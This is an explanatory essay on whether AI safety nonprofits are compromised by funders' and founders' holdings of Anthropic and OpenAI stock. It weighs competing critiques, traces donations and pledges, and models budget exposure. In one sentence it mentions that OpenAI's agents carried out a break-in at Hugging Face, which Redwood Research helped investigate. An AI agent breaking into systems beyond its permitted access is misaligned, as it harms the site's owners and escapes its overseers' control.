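# Are AI safety organizations compromised by AI-company stock? The charges and the evidence

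## What the critics allege and what they would have to show

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that research, evaluate or campaign on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most depend on grants, and much of the grant money comes from people who own stock in the companies that build the most capable AI models. The most relevant of these companies is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its declared priority.

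Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That day the New York Times described Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, in an article excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name. More money may follow, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story.

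Critics draw two different conclusions from this. Some say the stock makes safety groups go easy on Anthropic (the softness charge). Others say it gives the groups a financial incentive to spread fear and to back rules that protect large developers (the alarm charge). Critics often mix the two, and often move from saying that a group has a conflict of interest to saying that it is captured, which is a much stronger claim.

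### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted this definition in a 2009 report, and writers on research ethics still use it. For a safety group, the primary interest is getting the risks of AI right. A conflict can exist without anyone misbehaving. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* describes it as "only the potential or tendency for biased behavior to occur".

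Having an interest is not enough to create a conflict of interest, though. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* limits such conflicts to people who make expert judgments on behalf of others. An evaluator whose reports the public relies on clearly fits this description. A campaign group that openly wants AI development to stop fits it less well because few people consider it neutral, though legislators may still rely on its technical claims.

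*Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* defines bias as an inclination to favor certain viewpoints or readings of the evidence. A conflict of interest may or may not produce bias. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, has as its primary funder the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on safety funding, reports that SaferAI has nevertheless downgraded Anthropic three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first, and a critic could reply that its score would have fallen further under another funder. That may be true, but the critic would have to show it, because the funding alone establishes only a conflict of interest.

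Capture takes longer to develop. In the study of government agencies, the word means that regulation drifts away from the public interest and toward the interests of particular groups, and Goanta and colleagues (2026) use it in that sense in *Brainrot*. Safety groups regulate nobody, so applied to them the term means, more loosely, a lasting shift of positions toward the interests of an industry or company. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out about regulators. A large conflict of interest does not always lead to capture, however. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the stake is now worth billions. In a statement to the Times for its article on the day of the listing, he said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He risked little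 by saying this, and the listing went ahead, but one would not expect such a statement from a funder whose views had shifted to match the company's interests.

Bias can also exist without stock. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that many staff at the organizations monitoring Anthropic share a worldview with its employees. (Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker through which Moskovitz gives much of his money.) Someone who has believed for a decade that a careful company should be at the frontier will tend to be lenient toward Anthropic, whoever pays their salary. If funders then pick groups that already agree with them, this selection effect will make funding and views correlate across the field without anyone having changed position.

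### Four ties that go by one name

"Anthropic money" can mean at least four arrangements, and they put different people under different kinds of pressure.

A group can hold the stock in its endowment, in which case its trustees know that its budget rises and falls with the share price. One possible case is the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which took part in Anthropic's $124 million founding round in 2021, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar). The OpenAI Foundation is a far more visible example, though it is OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, not an outside watchdog. It holds 26 percent of the business, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

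More often, the critics mean stock owned by a group's funder. The group itself owns none of it and may not know what the funder owns. The share price affects the group only if the funder gives more when the stock rises or less when it falls. This has probably mattered less so far than critics suppose. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that this came overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune. Past grants therefore did not depend on Anthropic doing well, though future ones might.

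Stock pledged by Anthropic's founders and staff could influence groups that hope to receive some of it, even though most of the money has not arrived and the founders' pledge names no recipients. A group that would like a donation in 2027 has some reason to be agreeable in 2026. The company has also committed a 5 percent stake to what The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) describes as a public benefit fund. A group can refuse this kind of money in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions.

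Finally, a group's leaders may have a personal stake in an AI company, directly or through a spouse. They could then gain even if the group never received a dollar. The usual example is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage, and he now works at Anthropic.

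The remedies, like the pressures, depend on who owns the stock. A leader can sell shares or step back from a decision, and an endowment can sell its shares, but a grantee cannot make its funder sell. When a safety group truthfully says "we take no money from Anthropic", that rules out donations from the company, but the group's funders and directors may still own AI-company stock.

### The softness charge

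Set out as an argument, the softness charge runs like this:

1. A safety group's income, present or hoped for, comes from people who hold Anthropic stock.
2. Harsh findings about Anthropic, or laws that bind it, would lower the value of the stock or annoy the people who hold it.
3. The people who run the group know this and want the income to continue.
4. They therefore treat Anthropic more gently than they would if the money came from elsewhere.

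One half of the second premise is stronger than the other. The Associated Press put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion, and one critical report from a nonprofit seems unlikely to change that enough to affect anyone's grant, though a strict national law might. A nonprofit seems more likely to lose funding by annoying donors. Transformer quotes a commenter on the EA Forum who expects donors from inside the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favor charities aligned with their interests.

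Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Her accusation is about which groups a funder chooses. If she is right, the field as a whole could become gentler toward Anthropic without any group changing what it says. A critic would need different evidence to show that stock changed a group's views than to show that it determined which groups could afford to grow.

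### The alarm charge

The alarm charge starts from the same holdings and ends somewhere else:

1. Money from Anthropic stock pays for groups and writers who warn that AI is dangerous.
2. The warnings make the public and legislators more willing to regulate, and they also make Anthropic's products look powerful.
3. Regulation weighs more heavily on small developers than on large ones, so Anthropic gains on its competitors.
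4. The stock rises, its holders have more to give away, and the warnings get louder.

Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation in a post on X and described this loop as "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off." Bass says the loop runs through METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI and publishes Transformer.

The third premise has respectable theory behind it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from new technology may instead expose the public to regulatory capture, and that the danger grows where innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and companies know much more than their regulators. But whether a rule helps Anthropic depends on its terms. Requiring a license for everyone who trains a model would fit the charge well, but a law that applies only to companies above a certain size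 would put its costs on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spare small firms.

The first premise also supports the charge less than it appears to. A group that exists to warn about AI has a reason to keep warning no matter who funds it, including a donor with a Facebook fortune. With Anthropic stock, the money for warnings also grows as the company succeeds. So evidence that safety groups exaggerate, if somebody produced it, would not by itself show that the stock was the cause.

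### Why evidence for one charge can count against the other

Suppose a legislature considers a strict law that would require Anthropic to submit to outside audits and hold back any model that fails them. If the softness charge is right, a group with ties to Anthropic's stock will oppose the law, ask for a weaker one or stay quiet. If the alarm charge is right, the same group will campaign for it. Loud support is therefore evidence against softness and silence against alarm, so a critic who counts both as proof of corruption has a theory that no behavior could refute. Bass comes close to this in one post, arguing that METR cannot afford to disrupt the growth of Anthropic's stock and that the groups around it grow ever louder about doom.

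One narrower version of the allegations is coherent. Groups might push for rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. They would then sound alarmed about AI in general but gentle toward Anthropic, and both charges would be partly right. The way to check is to look at proposals where Anthropic's interests differ from safety advocates' stated aims.

One such proposal was a draft AI bill of Anthropic's that leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, which it modified. It would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. A group that had become lenient toward Anthropic would follow the company and accept the loss of the state laws, rather than fight to keep them as a group that wants as much regulation as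 possible would.

Calls for every developer to stop, including Anthropic, are hard to reconcile with either charge, since a halt would presumably be terrible for the stock. A defender of the alarm charge can answer that such calls never succeed and only add to the hype. That answer is somewhat plausible if the call is only a slogan, but much less so if it is a detailed bill with a chance of passing.

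### The chain from a holding to a changed position

Stock has compromised a group only if a holding exists, it creates an incentive in the direction the critic alleges, that incentive reaches the people who decide what the group says, and the group changes a position as a result.

The holding is usually the best documented of these, through company announcements, tax filings and investors' own statements, but the records have gaps. The Moskovitz spokesman would not name the nonprofit that received the Anthropic stake, though Bass says it is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traced 519 model evaluations to the organizations that ran them and to those organizations' funders, cautions that its data include only what evaluators and funders disclose.

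Critics mostly infer the incentive, often reasonably. The inference is stronger the more a group's next budget depends on the share price, but few critics work out how much it does. TNW makes the best case for a real incentive, though a future one. It argues that as AI equity replaces older fortunes as a source of funding, a fall in AI stocks would shrink the budget for auditing AI at the same time.

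Evidence that the incentive influenced anyone is rare. Such evidence might be a condition in a grant agreement, an email from a funder or testimony from a former employee. Critics usually point to close relationships instead. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Such ties make pressure possible, but they don't show that anyone applied it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but it also found no mechanism to ensure that it couldn't.

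The changed position is the part critics nearly always assume. Showing it would mean comparing what a group said before and after the money came, or comparing it with similar groups that have no such money. Outsiders seldom get to see even a single text under pressure. One exception is METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, which Anthropic had the right to veto: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they made minor changes after the company's comments and altered none of their conclusions. (The pressure there came from the terms of access. Stock had nothing to do with it.)

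Some critics reply that they don't need to prove the whole chain. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says, in discussing SaferAI, that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output". Financial auditing works this way, since owning a client's shares disqualifies an auditor even without proof that the auditor shaded the accounts. This seems right for an evaluator that others rely on, and a holding plus a plausible incentive is enough to justify demands for disclosure, recusal or a different funder. But that doesn't show that the evaluator's findings are wrong, or that they would have been different with other money. Anyone who says that AI-company stock *has* compromised the safety groups must prove all four links.

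### Timeline

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, on November 17, 2023. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic stake, as Fortune (2025) reported. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake early that year. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Anthropic's co-founders announced their 80 percent pledge in January 2026. On June 1 the company filed confidentially for a listing. Bass and Gyges published their criticisms on September 14 and 16. Anthropic committed the 5 percent stake in October, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026.

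## Who holds AI-company stock and how it reaches safety groups

Most of the AI-company stock connected to safety groups belongs to their funders and to Anthropic's founders and staff. The groups seem to own little of it, though the records are limited. Most people at Anthropic who have promised stock to charity cannot sell or donate it before spring 2027, so that stock has probably funded little so far.

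### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

Besides investing in Anthropic, Dustin Moskovitz served as a nonvoting observer on its board. In November 2025 Forbes estimated his and Cari Tuna's stake at $500 million. Tuna said the couple had moved it into a nonprofit because they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI, although they gave $30 million to its nonprofit in 2017. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) has the same figure for the Anthropic stake, but it appeared within days of the Forbes profile and probably isn't an independent estimate.

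The transfer stops the couple from profiting personally from the shares, which is the purpose their spokesman gave in the New York Times article that Jacobine excerpted. It does less about the conflict of interest, because a nonprofit now owns the stock and the philanthropy the couple lead still has a financial interest in Anthropic's success. If the share price rises, there is more money for grants.

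Critics say that the stake was worth more than $7 billion in 2026, which is plausible. At Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion, $7 billion is a little under half of one percent of the company. The same fraction would have been worth $500 million when the company was worth about $107 billion. Anthropic's valuation had reached $380 billion by February 2026, according to Transformer, so a figure near $107 billion at some point in 2025 is not far-fetched. (This ignores dilution from later share sales, which would make the stake somewhat smaller.)

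### What the tax filings and the prospectus can settle

The critics' claim that the stake went to Good Ventures, the couple's private foundation, is harder to check. US private foundations file a yearly public return, Form 990-PF, that lists their investments and large donors. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* compiles the foundation's returns through the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. The foundation ended that year with $7.94 billion in assets, after receiving $801 million in contributions. A transfer in early 2025 would fall in the next fiscal year, so these returns don't show whether Good Ventures received the shares.

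The next return, due by May 2026 even with the usual extension, is the obvious place to look, but totals alone won't settle the matter. Forbes put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion in November 2025, roughly $2 billion more than in June 2024. A rise of that size could easily have happened without any Anthropic stock, since the foundation took in $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023.

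If the couple chose another kind of nonprofit, the public may never see the holding. They could have used a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money while the donor recommends grants from it. Sponsors report totals for all their accounts together. They could also have used a social welfare organization, which does not have to name its donors publicly. The spokesman's decision not to name the nonprofit may be slight evidence that it was not Good Ventures, since that foundation's own tax return would reveal the gift, but press offices decline to answer questions for many reasons.

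The claim that Good Ventures holds the stake is plausible but unconfirmed, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is unlikely to settle it. US securities rules require the filing to list the holdings of directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock, so an investor with half of one percent of the company can be left off.

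The returns do show a different tie, through the foundation's board. In the year to June 2024 its three directors were Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan. Makan is a partner at ICONIQ, an investment firm that has a large interest in Anthropic and led its Series F funding round. He praised Anthropic in an announcement that Goldman Sachs carried. It is unclear how much this matters for safety groups, since the board mostly follows recommendations from elsewhere.

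### How the couple's money reaches safety groups

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, recommends almost all of the couple's grants. AI safety is one of its causes, alongside global health and animal welfare.

Coefficient provides a large share of AI safety funding, but nobody has established exactly how much. In October 2025 it conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, as Transformer reported. One informal estimate for 2026 puts its share at three-quarters, or about $1.2 billion of $1.6 billion, which looks too high. Coefficient expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and TNW reports that roughly half of this goes to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for AI safety, animal welfare and everything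 else. Coefficient could still supply more than half of the field's money, and a group that lost its support would have trouble replacing it.

A single grant can be large relative to the group that receives it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

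Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, rejects the idea that it belongs to Anthropic's camp. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Smith also describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI money. Berger's statement and Smith's description can both be true, since Coefficient's money so far has come mostly from Facebook. Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much would come, because the donors at Anthropic will each decide for themselves.

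Coefficient published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The policy requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of their close relationships and financial interests and to update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then decide whether a staff member must disclose a conflict to the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. The summary does not cover the holdings of the donors whose money the staff give away, which is the interest that critics of the field complain about.

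### Jaan Tallinn and other early investors

Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn has said about half of his giving does not appear in the fund's published list. Public records document his investment much better than how much of it he still holds.

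Tallinn has been unusually open about the link between his investments and his grants. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he accepts that his giving rises and falls with his net worth. He also argues that the world needs his philanthropy more if AI advances quickly, which is when his AI investments would do best. This is a reasonable hedge for a donor worried about AI, but it also means that the budgets of the safety groups he funds depend to some degree on AI companies doing well.

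This dependence is weaker than it sounds. When asked why SFF had not funded more groups, Tallinn cited cryptocurrency prices and how little of his wealth he could readily turn into cash. He has also said that he hesitated to invest in Anthropic because doing so would signal approval of it, and that he still can't see that the world would clearly be better if he had declined.

Funders outside effective altruism also wanted the stock. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for $884 million, Fortune reported. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Kubzansky, the head of the Omidyar Network, heard that nearly 30 million of those shares were for sale and immediately called the president of the Ford Foundation, then nearly a dozen others. A critic who looks only at donors tied to effective altruism will miss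 financially exposed funders of this kind.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged to give away 80 percent of them. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at $79.4 billion in October, using the price from the last private funding round. A few weeks later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the $83 offering price.

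The founders' pledges are not binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or the amounts. They also face the longest lockup, the period after a listing during which insiders may not sell. It can last until November 2027, although they may be able to sell part of their stock around May.

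The founders could also give away most of their shares and still help control the company. Under the governance plan that Sataua describes, a special share gives the founders together 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she retains 2 percent of the ordinary shares held at the listing. A safety group funded by a founder who had donated the other 98 percent would therefore still be taking money from someone who helps run the company.

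Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, first set out the pledge in an essay on AI's risks and tied it to the danger of extreme wealth concentration, which suggests that much of the money could go to other causes. But 1 percent of $112 billion is about $1.1 billion, more than half of what Coefficient expected to give to all its causes in 2026. Even a small chance of receiving some of that could matter to a nonprofit with a budget of a few million dollars.

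### Staff donations and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for donating equity. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer staff one to one. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share. Unlike the founders' pledge, at least some of these pledges are binding. One employee has described a legally binding pledge of half their equity.

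On those figures, about 70 percent of the stock donated through staff giving would come from the company. This creates a problem for safety groups that refuse corporate money but accept gifts from individual employees. If an early employee gives $1 million in shares and the company adds $3 million to the same group, the group has received a corporate donation three times as large as the personal one. The group can still call the whole $4 million personal if its donation policy does not mention matching.

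Much of the stock will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which have no yearly payout requirement, so the money can sit for years. When a fund does make a grant, the recipient's accounts may show only the name of the sponsoring charity. Tracing a safety group's income back to Anthropic stock will then depend on what the group or the donor discloses.

Safety groups have prepared for this unevenly. METR restricts whose money it takes. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on donations from the staff of frontier developers. A group without a published policy may not have taken any such money, but it will find that harder to prove.

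Anthropic also has a separate Public Benefit Fund. The company put 846.8 million shares into it, worth about $74 billion on November 23, and its board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, but it has not announced when payments will start. Since Anthropic owns the fund outright, a group that accepted a grant from it could not truthfully say it takes no money from Anthropic.

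### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's case is simpler because a single nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds the stock openly. TNW reported that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. One of its main areas is AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Berger told Smith that this area overlaps with work Coefficient has funded. State attorneys general require the foundation to focus on safety and security, according to Fortune (2026).

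A safety group funded by the OpenAI Foundation would depend on a frontier developer's stock more directly than one funded by Good Ventures does. The foundation controls OpenAI and owes its wealth to it, while Moskovitz made his fortune elsewhere and has no role at Anthropic. Critics of safety funding have nonetheless concentrated on Anthropic, perhaps partly because the Anthropic money is harder to trace, which leaves more to uncover.

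### Do safety groups own the stock themselves?

Documentation is limited, and none of the filings and statements described so far shows a group that evaluates models or campaigns on AI risk holding Anthropic or OpenAI shares in its own endowment. The closest case is the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round but is mainly a grantmaker.

The lack of evidence for such holdings is only weak evidence that they don't exist. Most safety groups are public charities, which file a different tax form from private foundations and report much of their investment by category, so a modest holding doesn't have to be listed by name. Many have little or no endowment and depend on a succession of grants.

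A few safety groups almost certainly hold AI-company stock indirectly, since any endowment in a broad US stock index fund owns Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Such a holding is too diluted to create much of an incentive. Donated shares could matter more. When Anthropic's lockups end in 2027, some donors may give stock directly, and a group that keeps the shares in the hope of further gains will then have the conflict of interest that critics already attribute to it. A group could avoid this by selling the shares as soon as it receives them.

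### How much the share price could matter to a group

Suppose a funder keeps 60 percent of its assets in one company's stock and supplies 40 percent of a safety group's budget, and suppose that its grants rise and fall in proportion to its assets. The effect of the stock on the group is then the product of three numbers:

change in the group's budget = share of budget from the funder × share of the funder's assets in the stock × change in the stock price

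If the stock loses half its value, the group loses 12 percent of its budget (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12). On a $30 million budget, that is $3.6 million, enough to force layoffs.

But a safety group doesn't control whether the stock halves, so its financial incentive to soften a report depends on how much the report itself would move the share price. Even if one nonprofit's report lowered Anthropic's share price by 0.1 percent, erasing $1.5 billion of the company's value, the group's budget would fall by only 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.001 × $30 million, or $7,200. An organization of that size seems unlikely to change its findings to save $7,200.

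The answer depends on how concentrated the funder's wealth is. Critics value the couple's Anthropic stake at $7 billion. Forbes puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation at $10 billion. If the stake is added to those two figures, it makes up about a quarter of the total. This is a rough guess because the figures are up to a year apart. An Anthropic employee with no other savings would have nearly 100 percent of their wealth in the company. In each case below, the funder supplies 40 percent of a $30 million budget.

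| Share of funder's assets in the stock | Loss if the stock halves | Loss if a report lowers the price by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (rough guess for Moskovitz and Tuna) | $1.5 million | $3,000 |
| 60% (the example) | $3.6 million | $7,200 |
| 100% (employee with no other wealth) | $6 million | $12,000 |

Real grants probably follow the share price less closely than this, since foundations tend to keep their spending fairly steady from year to year and often commit money in advance. So the figures in the last column are more likely too high than too low.

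The same arithmetic applies to the alarm charge. Even if a frightening report raised the stock by 0.1 percent, the group in the example would gain only $7,200, which is a small incentive to spread fear.

Laws are a partial exception, because a strict national law might lower the stock's value by 10 percent, which would cost the group $720,000. But one group's campaigning rarely decides whether a law passes. If the group's support raised the odds of passage by one percentage point, the expected cost would again be $7,200.

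If the funder is annoyed and leaves, the group loses the whole $12 million grant. A harsh report that raised the chance of this by one percentage point would have an expected cost of $120,000, nearly 17 times the cost through the share price. The two costs are equal when the report raises the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. Someone running a safety group can't estimate a risk that small, and could easily worry about a much larger one.

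So if AI-company stock influences what groups say, it is much more likely to do so through fear of displeasing a funder than through the share price. The effect would then depend on what displeases that funder. An Anthropic founder might dislike a harsh report on the company, while Moskovitz, who has publicly asked Anthropic to slow down, might be more annoyed by a flattering one.

Selection by funders is even more likely, because it can happen without anyone at a group being afraid or changing what they say. Transformer suggested that donors from Anthropic would probably favor groups that run evaluations, do technical research or write pragmatic policy proposals, and that MIRI and PauseAI would receive little of the money. Giving by Anthropic's staff has barely begun, so this is a prediction about 2027 and later and can't explain positions that groups took in 2024.

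### What insiders concede about their incentives

Some people with large financial interests in AI companies have discussed their incentives in public. After Holden Karnofsky gave up his role in Open Philanthropy's grants and before he joined Anthropic, a reader pointed out that he might be among the people with the most to lose financially from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he planned to do anything about it. Karnofsky answered that his wife, Daniela Amodei, did not plan to sell all her equity. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how the company was governed. He added that a sale would make little difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president.

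This answer is frank, and the last part seems right. It also shows that selling the stock, the usual remedy, can do little when the tie is a marriage. In his defense, Karnofsky said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the value of the equity. He did not expect everyone to find this reassuring.

Karnofsky later led the writing of a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The February 2026 version calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. But, as Transformer noted, Karnofsky himself had pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might serve as reviewers. A senior person at Anthropic has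 thus said something close to the first premise of the softness charge.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to work on Claude's character. A commenter on his post about the decision asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his own evaluation might later suggest that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that employees who hold stock lose money when the company puts safety ahead of commercial success, and that they could lose a great deal if it dropped out of the AI race. He thought refusing the equity would do a lot to solve this, though a salary can bias people too. He planned to accept it for the time being and reconsider later. His reasons included being able to donate, as well as family, security and the freedom to fund his own projects.

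Another Anthropic employee took a more relaxed view in the same discussion. This person's hopes for what philanthropy could achieve depended on the stock of all their colleagues, who wanted to give to similar causes, so owning shares personally added almost nothing to the existing incentive. By this logic, a researcher at a safety nonprofit who owns no stock, and whose employer owns none, may still want Anthropic to prosper because its success would pay for the work the researcher thinks most important.

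That complicates the calculation above, which counts only what a group would lose from its own budget. Someone who cares about the whole field would count a much larger loss. A 0.1 percent fall in the share price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by $112 million, and if 5 percent of the pledge went to AI safety, the field would lose $5.6 million. An idealistic person could care more about that than about a $7,200 cut to their own group's budget. It is unknown whether many people in safety groups think this way.

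The same employee thought that friends and colleagues distort people's judgment far more than equity does, and reported never consciously considering the stock when arguing inside Anthropic for things that would cost the company money. A commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt such a claim.

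## What the published funding maps show and what they leave out

Most of the published charges rest on funding maps, drawn as diagrams or written out in prose. To make one, a critic picks a safety group, finds out who funds it and where its staff used to work, and follows each tie until it reaches an AI company or someone who owns part of one. These maps have revealed real connections that few people outside the field knew about. Their totals are much less reliable, and none of the main examples shows a safety group changing what it said because of AI-company stock.

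### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of then Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had one of these fellows in the office. A fourth fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI.

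The critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms." They thought people who warn of disaster were being soft on companies, because talk of distant catastrophe would protect those companies from regulation now. By 2026 many critics were saying nearly the opposite, that the same warnings would lead to too much regulation.

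The program belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later added the amounts, $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the paper that the AI industry was inserting "its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Stretton overstates the tie, since the money came from a couple who made their fortune at Facebook and owned a small part of Anthropic. But a law that affects AI companies also affects that investment.

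Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views and leaves the fellows' work to their host offices. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is a decent answer to the claim that Horizon instructs its fellows, but a weaker one to the claim that the program changes who works on AI in Congress, which is its purpose.

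The Examiner came closest to finding an effect in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Any American company that buys a lot of chips, including Anthropic, would plausibly benefit. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and the office did not respond. The fellow was in a position to influence the bill, but so were many national security hawks who wanted tighter chip exports for their own reasons.

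### The donors behind the evaluators

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, published in June 2026, charges that groups that test and score AI companies are soft on them. It found that SaferAI has received money from Jaan Tallinn, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on the method behind its ratings. It also found that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. A funding map can establish a gap like that beyond dispute, and SaferAI could fix it in a week.

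The essay also reports that the Center for AI Safety got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. A $10.9 million AI safety program at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who applied there to get away from the dominant private funder would still have been applying to a program it was involved in.

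The essay puts Coefficient's giving at about $336 million, which it describes in one place as AI safety grants since 2017 and in another as grants to all causes since 2011. TNW puts the total for all causes at about $7 billion, roughly 20 times as much. The essay also says that the Anthropic founders' pledge, which it values at $37.8 billion, is roughly seven times the $336 million, when it is about 112 times that amount.

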